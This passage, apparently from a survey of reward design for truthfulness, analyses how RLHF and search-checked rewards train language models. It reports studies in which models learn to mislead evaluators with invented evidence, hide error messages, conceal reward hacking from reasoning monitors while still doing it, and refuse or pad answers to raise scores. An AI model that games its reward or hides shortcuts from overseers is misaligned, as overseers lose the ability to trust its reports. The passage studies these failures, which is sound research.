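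However, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the log, understands how the environment works and reasons perfectly. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors would read a missing message as a certain failure and value this behaviour at its true 3.0. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, since a real evaluator doesn't know the policy so precisely. Even then, the evaluator's estimates only have to be right on average. An evaluator who knew that the policy dated every claim could correctly expect 70% of them to be true without knowing which ones.

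A less demanding idea is to leave the evaluator's view as it is but include it in the learning algorithm. If the algorithm knows the belief $B$, it can search for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator saw. Lang and colleagues proved that the choices then determine the return up to a constant and any function $G'$ that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that satisfies

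$$\sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G'(\vec{s}) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } \vec{o}.$$

Adding such a function changes the value of particular sequences but not the expected value of any log, so it doesn't affect the evaluator's choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. An algorithm can therefore infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the choices. It could give a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a low value to success without, and still predict every choice correctly. A policy trained on those values would suppress errors.

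In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. The modified version failed in the hidden-error example with the numbers in the table above. Lang and colleagues also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's belief cause only small errors in the learned return. But a developer would still need a fairly accurate model of what labellers assume about facts they have not checked, and those assumptions differ from person to person.

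### Convincing people without being right

Experiments with trained models show similar effects. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. A second 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

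The researchers trained the first model with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. The table also gives the percentage of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

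| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Much of this happened because evaluators lost clues that an output was wrong. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed.

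Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But the evaluators had the passage in front of them, so they were limited more by time than by missing information. The experiment therefore shows what happens when evaluators could find the errors but usually don't.

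In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. Only the chatbot had a table of each product's features. A larger language model played the customers and, without seeing the table, rated the service as soon as the conversation ended. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' true benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing.

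The researchers then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted, before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and true benefit then rose together. The outcomes affected only the comparisons used for training, so facts added at labelling time can help. They may have helped so much here because the chatbot already had the relevant facts in its prompt and could learn to report them.

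A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often the chatbot said the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The table gives the percentages for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Chatbot's information about the feature | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5 | 97.8 |
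| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks it | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the model's tendency to report the truth more than it had distorted its beliefs about what was true. A detector that reads the model's internal state might therefore still catch a false claim when the answer gives no sign of it. This may be hard in practice, though. One such detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models.

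Training on human preferences doesn't always make models less truthful. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions deceived less in cooperative tasks, by up to 70% in conversations about nutrition, but often deceived more in more strategic tasks, such as negotiating over a house. This fits the theory, which predicts trouble when a falsehood improves the score and the evaluator can't detect it.

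### Penalizing what a model writes about its shortcuts

A developer can also create a blind spot by penalizing the evidence of a harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking, which here means taking shortcuts such as satisfying a test without solving the problem, became 61% less frequent over the run. But the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

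Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26% during the run. If that figure and the shares cover the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention would have increased about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a similar run without pressure on the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's explanation that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was not part of any production model's training, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

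*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be real progress if the measurement examined what the models did, but a measurement based on what they wrote about their actions would also show improvement in a model that had only stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

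Li and colleagues tried to remove the blind spot by training a second model, the monitor, to find deception in the complete record of an agent's actions. A separate verifier checks what the monitor flags, and the agent loses reward for each deception the verifier confirms. The penalty must outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. In the CUDA example, hiding errors has an observed return 1 point higher than logging them, and a failure occurs half the time, so the penalty for each hidden failure must exceed 2 points if the monitor finds them all, or 4 if it finds half. On three sets of agent tasks, this method reduced deception more than the alternatives the researchers tested, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent.

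Developers also need to know which part of training is making a behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring this. In the local history example, this measurement might show that the reward was making dates more common, but checking whether the dates were right would still require looking them up.

### Hedging and abstaining

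A policy can also raise its score by making fewer risky claims. It can hedge ("this may have opened in the 1930s"), abstain ("I don't know") or leave out a person's name. A text-only reward model can recognize and reward all three.

But ordinary training often discourages models from admitting uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize refusals and admissions of uncertainty, so training on their preferences teaches models to assert things by default. The product experiments support this argument. When the chatbot had no information about a feature, it admitted uncertainty 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards.

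Rewards for correct answers can have a similar effect. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) report in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement training could reduce refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. A careful reader could tell from the text that these problems were unanswerable, because they were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. It is harder to teach a model to abstain when its memory is unreliable, because the question may give no sign of that.

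Whether abstaining reduces harm depends on which claims the policy withholds. Suppose it is uncertain about the 30 local history claims that originally had no date, and withholds those.

| What the policy does | True claims made | False claims made | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all 100 claims | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Withholds the 30 it is least certain of | 60 | 10 | 14% |
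| Withholds 30 at random | 49 | 21 | 30% |
| Withholds all 100 | 0 | 0 | None made |

Withholding the uncertain claims removes 20 falsehoods and 10 truths. Withholding claims at random also reduces the number of falsehoods, but the remaining claims are no more reliable than before. If the reward model can't identify which claims are uncertain, it rewards "I don't know" equally under both policies. It also can't check whether "I don't know" is true, so a policy might learn to claim ignorance about questions it could have answered correctly.

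Shorter answers can make a policy look more truthful in the same way. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), an apparent gain in factuality came largely from shorter outputs, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Suppose each claim independently has a 30% chance of being false. An answer with ten claims then has a 97% chance of containing an error, while an answer with two has a 51% chance. Cutting eight claims nearly halves the share of answers with an error, although each remaining claim is as unreliable as before. The shorter answer is still better if the missing claims were padding, but not if the user needed them.

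Hedging works best when it shows the reader which claims to check. If 30 of a policy's 100 claims are uncertain, hedging only those 30 shows the reader where most of the errors are, while adding "may" to all 100 shows only that the policy is sometimes wrong. *Machine Bullshit* classes phrases such as "many experts say" as "weasel words" because they sound authoritative but leave nothing definite to check. A reward model that favours cautious wording could make these phrases more common without making the policy better at identifying its errors.

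Hedging also does little to prevent harms to people. "Colin Arkwell may be in treatment for alcoholism" can damage his reputation or expose his illness almost as much as the plain statement. Leaving out his name does more good if the answer doesn't depend on who he is, as when a user asks how an employer should support a driver with a drinking problem. But this protects Arkwell only if the other details don't identify him, and his neighbours might recognise him from "the driver of the last bus to Cromer".

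When a user asks who the mayor is or which company recalled a faulty heater, the answer is a name. A policy that avoids names in such cases prevents very little harm and may cause some, since the user might keep using the heater.

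## Rewards that check claims by searching

A text-only reward model often lacks the facts it needs to teach a policy what claims it should leave out. A search engine can supply those facts. A search-checked reward scores an answer by how well it agrees with retrieved documents.

### Policies that supply their own evidence

In the earliest systems of this kind, the policy did the searching. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations and cited them in its answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with word-for-word quotations, and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) could show evidence from a Google search beside its reply. People compared answers together with their evidence, and reward models learned from those comparisons.

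A reward model can check whether an answer that quotes its sources is faithful to those quotations. But a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false, as the GopherCite paper shows. For example, an answer claiming that Red Bull gives you wings can accurately quote the company's slogan.

The policy also chooses the evidence. Suppose nine web pages say that a bridge opened in 1931 and one says 1934. A policy that has written 1934 can quote only the page that agrees, so the reward model never receives the other nine.

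In the more recent designs below, the developer's software chooses the documents instead. The policy usually writes from memory without receiving them, so they affect only its reward.

### From an answer to a score

Many of these rewards use VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker from 2024, or something similar. The process has four steps:

1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the answer into single statements that someone could look up.
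2. Retrieve documents. The software searches the web for each claim and keeps the most relevant passages.
3. Judge each claim. A language model compares the claim with the passages.
4. Combine the verdicts into one number.

The score depends on how claims are extracted and judged. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives prompts for both steps. Under the extraction prompt, the model must replace pronouns with names, copy claims exactly even if they look false, and leave out opinions and advice. The judging prompt allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. A claim is inconclusive if the passages do not cover all of it, if they conflict, or if it is unclear whom or what the claim is about.

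Suppose a user asks about the Tarn Bridge, and the policy replies: "The Tarn Bridge opened in 1934. Ada Finch designed it. It is 212 metres long and carries trams and cars. The foreman, Tom Reddy, kept a diary of the work. It is well worth a visit." The policy invented the diary. The checker extracts six claims and ignores the last sentence, which is an opinion.

| Claim | Retrieved passages | Verdict |
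|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Bridge opened in 1934 | A county history gives 1931 | Contradicted |
| Ada Finch designed the Tarn Bridge | The county history agrees | Supported |
| The Tarn Bridge is 212 metres long | An engineering register agrees | Supported |
| The Tarn Bridge carries trams | A tram timetable agrees | Supported |
| The Tarn Bridge carries cars | A road map agrees | Supported |
| Tom Reddy, the foreman, kept a diary of the work | Nothing about a diary | Inconclusive |

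The diary would get the same verdict if it were real but nobody had written about it online.

### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that the documents support. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, uses the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W.$$

The first term measures precision, the share of claims that have support. The second measures detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, and its $W$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The Tarn Bridge answer has four supported claims out of six, so its first term is 4/7, or 0.57.

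Chen and colleagues use a simpler rule, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the documents do not contradict the answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Their checker skips the extraction step and uses a language model to look for contradictions between the whole answer and the retrieved passages. The Tarn Bridge answer scores 0 because it gives the wrong year.

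The table compares the precision term with the binary reward for several versions of the answer.

| Answer | $F$ | $T$ | $F/(T+1)$ | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Year corrected | 5 | 6 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Year corrected, diary removed | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Year corrected, five more inventions like the diary | 5 | 11 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Year corrected, diary removed, ten true facts about bridges in general | 15 | 15 | 0.94 | 1 |
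| Only the designer's name | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with one true claim scores 0.50, while an answer with fifteen scores 0.94. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that the formula therefore rewards extra detail even when $\lambda$ is zero. Extra true claims raise the score whether or not they are about the Tarn Bridge.

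The binary reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a complete and accurate answer, so it never favours answering. Chen and colleagues rely on the penalty for drifting from the original policy to encourage answering. The original policy usually tries to answer, so replacing a correct answer with "I don't know" increases the penalty without earning extra reward.

### Training with the graded reward

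*Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained Llama 3.1 8B with its reward. Precision here means the percentage of claims that VeriScore found to be supported, averaged over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
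|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision wrote the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. The researchers found that it was adding true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

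The relevance term largely fixed this. The main model uses precision and relevance, with no separate term for detail. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and its answers contain 23% more supported claims.

The researchers used different language models in training and testing, both to check claims and to compare answers. This makes it less likely that the policy only learned the quirks of one checker. But VeriScore counted supported claims in both training and testing, and no people checked the results.

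### Training with the binary reward

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on real users' prompts and measured its hallucination rate on long and short answers. For long answers, the rate is the percentage of claims that the retrieved passages don't support. For short answers, it is the percentage of questions that the model answers wrongly when it may also say "I don't know". PopQA asks about subjects of varying popularity, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Higher is better in the last two columns, which measure general quality with AlpacaEval and an average over ten benchmarks that include mathematics and code.

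| Reward | Biographies | Other long answers | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced the average hallucination rate from 61.9% to 37.5% on long answers and from 60.6% to 27.6% on short ones. General quality hardly changed. The VeriScore reward also reduced hallucinations, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points.

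Most of the improvement on short answers came from the model declining to answer more often. Based on the published percentages, the untrained model got about 204 out of 1,000 PopQA questions right and 712 wrong. After training, it got about 180 right and 268 wrong, and declined to answer 552. When the researchers told both versions to guess, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so training had little effect on which facts the model knew.

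The long answers changed in a similar way. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model must have had some information about which of its claims were doubtful, and training taught it to use that information.

The quality scores call for caution. The researchers stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the quality benchmarks, so the same benchmarks helped select the model and grade it. The results also depended on the drift penalty. When it was too weak, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers that seldom contradicted anything.

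### Search compared with text alone

The LLM judge in the table rated overall quality, and training on its ratings made long answers less accurate. One reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the judge raised a sample answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale after they corrected a factual error in it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *RLAC*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write biographies, once with ArmoRM, a text-only reward model, and once with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of incorrect facts per biography.

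| Reward | Four sentences | Eight sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, text-only | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Every fact checked | 3.6 | 3.8 |

ArmoRM, the text-only reward model, improved the longer biographies but made the shorter ones worse, while checking every fact against Wikipedia improved both. The comparison somewhat favours the Wikipedia check because the same checker graded the test. The test also covered only 50 people. ArmoRM scores general quality, so a text-only model trained specifically on factual errors might do better.

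### Claims that the documents do not mention

The binary reward fails to catch inventions that the documents do not mention. Its checking prompt explicitly gives a score of 1 to an answer containing information missing from the documents, as long as nothing in the answer contradicts them, so the Tarn Bridge diary passes.

This problem is worse for poorly documented subjects. Suppose the retrieved passages contradict each invented claim with probability $q$, independently of the others. An answer with $k$ invented claims then gets the full reward with probability $(1-q)^k$. For a famous bridge, $q$ might be 0.8, and an answer with three invented claims would get the full reward less than 1% of the time. For an obscure bridge, $q$ might be 0.05, and the same answer would get it 86% of the time.

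The way Chen and colleagues collected documents makes the problem worse. To save time, they searched for a reference answer to each prompt in advance and stored up to ten pages. If the policy later invents something on a point that the reference answer doesn't cover, the stored pages may not cover it either. They also dropped every prompt with fewer than three documents because the checker would have had too little evidence, which removed many of the obscure subjects on which language models invent the most.

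Their tests suggest that the policy did not take much advantage of this. The tests on long answers counted a claim as wrong if the documents did not support it, so a policy that filled its answers with uncheckable inventions would have done badly. Instead, the rate of unsupported claims fell sharply, including on a benchmark that emphasizes rare subjects. The reward still permits this behaviour, though, and a longer training run or a weaker drift penalty might produce it.

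Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) close the gap with a stricter rule in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. An answer gets a reward of 1 only if a reference document supports every claim, with small deductions for poor formatting and thin content. An answer would therefore lose the whole reward for including the invented diary, but also for including a true claim that the document leaves out.

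Training made the answers more accurate but much shorter. On biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2. The share of answers without errors rose from 5% to 44%, but this figure counts refusals as error-free because they contain no claims. The trained models refused about 30% of these questions, so only about 14 of the 44 points may come from answers that made claims.

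Models also learn caution more easily than facts. When Wang and colleagues trained another model, MiMo-7B, its rate of wrong answers to trivia questions fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while accuracy rose only slightly. Accuracy began to climb steadily only after that rate had levelled off.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated five training methods from earlier papers. Four of them check claims against retrieved documents: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The fifth, FAITH, uses a reward model trained on known answers to short questions.

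The researchers first tried each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and three measures for biographies.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Supported claims, % | Supported and relevant claims, % |
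|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. FAITH had the highest percentages for biographies only because its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model's. The method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* made one small but significant gain of 1.7 points on a biography score that combines relevant precision with the number of relevant supported claims.

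KnowRL shows how rewarding refusals can distort a score. Its correctness reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, answering gets $3p - 1$ points on average, which is more than refusing gets only when $p$ is above two thirds. KnowRL's released model refused 93% of a sample of 500 difficult questions. Its reported accuracy, which leaves out refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

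True but irrelevant claims also earned high rewards. When the researchers asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy trained with the graded reward replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 for precision and zero for relevance, but the relevance term can add at most 0.1, too little to offset the precision score.

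Such claims appeared in 36% of this policy's biographies. They were about as common in biographies from the other methods, except FAITH, whose answers were too short to contain many. The reward clearly gives credit for padding, but the comparison does not show that training on it produced more padding.

These results do not show that search-checked rewards fail in general. The researchers used one base model with 8 billion parameters, trained small add-on adapters instead of all its weights, and ran each method once. They used the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and predicted beforehand that the gain would be far smaller than the published one. Some earlier gains replicated in their original settings. FLAME again made a 70-billion-parameter model's biographies more accurate than standard training did, but its claim to do so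 without making answers less helpful did not replicate.

### A second test of the binary reward

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both the graded reward and the binary one, which the reproduction study left out. Precision is again the percentage of claims that are supported. Coverage is the number of supported claims as a percentage of a typical number for that kind of question, capped at 100%. The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage for each answer, averaged over all answers.

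| Model and reward | Precision | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, graded | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before reward training | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |

On Qwen3-8B, the model Chen and colleagues used, the binary reward raised precision by only 2.4 points. On Llama, both rewards raised the combined score by more than 6 points, but the gain came entirely from coverage. The policy made more supported claims, while the share of its claims that lacked support stayed about the same.

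This is much weaker than the original result, and it is hard to know which is closer to the truth. Luo and colleagues used different training prompts and a different measure. They also trained these models as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to look for the best settings. At the least, using Chen and colleagues' reward does not guarantee the large reductions they reported.

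When Luo and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-8B retrieved documents as it wrote, its combined score on biographies rose from 39.9 to 84.4. On the same test without documents, neither reward raised the score by more than 0.2 points. A search-checked reward uses documents during training, but the trained policy still has to write from memory unless the developer gives it a search tool.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

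Precision rewards measure only the claims that an answer makes, so leaving something out costs little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried to correct this with rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer to a particular question should cover. Two language models each wrote a rubric for every question, and a third merged them. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W.$$

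Here $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the share of the rubric covered. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. Required points make up 0.8 of $C$, and optional points make up the other 0.2 but count only when the answer covers all the required ones.

Suppose the rubric for the Tarn Bridge requires the opening year and the designer. Ten true facts about other bridges would no longer help, because they cover neither point. A complete, fully supported answer could score 1.0. Naming only the designer would give $C$ = 0.4 and a total of 0.66, if the judge did not prefer that answer. A complete answer with one unsupported detail could score at most 0.5. The cautious partial answer would therefore still score higher than the complete answer with one unsupported detail, but the gap would be smaller than with a reward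 based only on $G$, which would give them 1 and 0.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of numbers are percentages, and the last is the percentage of creative writing comparisons that the model won against a fixed competitor.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Rubric covered | Claims per answer | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
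| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| Support, rubric, relevance | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 37.6 |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what users needed, and the model's creative writing got worse. The combined reward improved every measure but kept less than a third of the gain in full support, partly because the answers were longer. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, the combined reward kept more than half of the gain and also improved coverage.

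Rubrics bring back some dependence on stored knowledge. Half of the training prompts came with a document, but the other half were ordinary user questions without one. The language models that wrote rubrics for those questions had to rely on stored knowledge to select the important facts. If a model had stored the claim that the Tarn Bridge famously collapsed, its rubric might require the answer to mention the collapse.

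Wu and colleagues used a second language model, the critic, to pick out one fact in each answer that is likely to be wrong, and a checker looks up only that fact. The critic earns the reward if the fact is wrong, and the policy earns it if the fact is right. Training both models together pushes the critic to find the policy's current weaknesses. On eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact reached 86.7% and took more than five times as many checks. The checker used in training also graded the test, as in their other comparison.

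Luo and colleagues used search to make training examples instead of a reward. They checked each step of a model's written reasoning with VeriScore and marked it as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer so that it depended only on reliable steps. After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B marked its own steps as it reasoned and left doubtful material out of its answers. Its precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while coverage fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Search was used only to label the training examples, so the trained model depends on its own estimate of which steps are reliable.

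### Errors in the checker and its sources

A search-checked reward can be wrong even when the right page exists. Two researchers from the reproduction study labelled the same 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, judging only whether the retrieved evidence supported each claim. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support. A policy trained on these verdicts would lose reward for many supported claims.

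The scores also depend on which documents are used to check the claims. The researchers checked the same biographies again, using each person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, although its answers had not changed. Changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method did, and it also changed the ranking of the methods.

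Extraction is also unstable. When the researchers scored the same answers twice, fewer than half produced identical lists of claims. Some extracted claims were just song titles. Others repeated the same fact in slightly different words, and each version counted as another supported claim.

If a page is false, a checker can compare the claim with it correctly and still give the wrong verdict. When many websites repeat a myth, a policy gains reward for repeating it and may lose reward for correcting it. The checker is prompted to consider whether a source is trustworthy, but it has to judge this from the web address, the text and its own stored knowledge. Stored pages, like stored knowledge, can also go out of date, and they stay that way until someone repeats the search. None of these studies reports planting false pages among the sources to measure the effect.

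Such errors reduce the binary reward more than the graded reward when an answer makes many claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 true claims, and each has a 2% chance of being checked against a page that wrongly contradicts it. Under the graded reward, the answer loses about 2% of its precision score on average. Under the binary reward, it has a 33% chance of losing the whole reward, since the probability that none of the 20 claims is contradicted is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. An answer with two true claims would lose the whole reward only 4% of the time, so errors in the sources add to the policy's incentive to write less.

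## Choosing a check and paying for it

A search engine can supply many of the facts that a text-only reward model lacks, but no web page shows whether a policy ran its tests. Checking every claim in a training run also takes millions of searches. A developer therefore has to decide which check suits each harm and whether that check is worth the price.

### What a check is worth

Choosing a check starts with identifying the deciding fact, the one that makes the answer harmful or harmless. For "The council approved the plan by seven votes to two", that fact is the result of the vote. For "I ran the tests and they all passed", it is what the policy did.

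The choice of check also depends on who holds the fact. The developer has the policy's logs and training corpus, and can rerun the policy to see what it would tell a different user. A council may publish its minutes, but perhaps only Colin Arkwell and his doctor know about his treatment. Some facts, such as an unrecorded birthday, are not known to anyone.

The developer then has to learn the fact while the policy is still training. Running a program can take seconds, but a user may take years to find out whether pension advice was sound. The experiment that used simulated customers to train a chatbot avoided this delay by simulating the outcome too, which works only if the simulation is accurate.

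Finally, the harm avoided has to exceed the cost. Let $e_0$ be the error rate without the check, $e_1$ the error rate with it, $L$ the loss from one error and $c$ the cost of one check. The check pays if

$$(e_0 - e_1)\,L > c.$$

In the local history example, the date clue left 20 errors in 100 claims and the lookup left 6.5, a difference of 13.5. If a lookup costs 1 cent, it pays when an error costs more than 1/0.135, or about 7.4 cents. But a policy can learn to put a date on every claim, which raises the number of errors without a lookup to 30. The lookup then pays when an error costs more than 4.3 cents. A developer who measures $e_0$ only before training will undervalue the lookup.

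A check that cannot change the verdict is worthless, however accurate it is. Suppose the earlier claims about the bus driver's alcoholism and the councillor's bribes are each as likely to be true as false. A reward model that always penalizes the claim about the driver is wrong 2.5% of the time. Learning whether the claim is true doesn't lower that rate, because the answer is probably harmful either way. Always penalizing the claim about the councillor is wrong 47.5% of the time, and learning whether it is true cuts this to 2.5%. If investigating the claim about the councillor costs $500, it is worth doing when an error costs more than about $1,100.

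### Running code

Running a program shows how it behaves on the inputs tried, which can reveal errors that LLM judges miss. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* paired correct solutions to 310 competition programming problems with incorrect ones by GPT-4. Judges without tools preferred the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the judges favoured text by models like themselves. When one GPT-4o judge could run code, its score rose from 38% to 72%.

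On easy programming problems, the same tool lowered the judges' accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Without it, they were right more than 97% of the time, so running code could correct few errors, and the researchers suspect that it added noise. In the rule's terms, $e_0 - e_1$ was negative, so the check would not have been worth using even if it were free.

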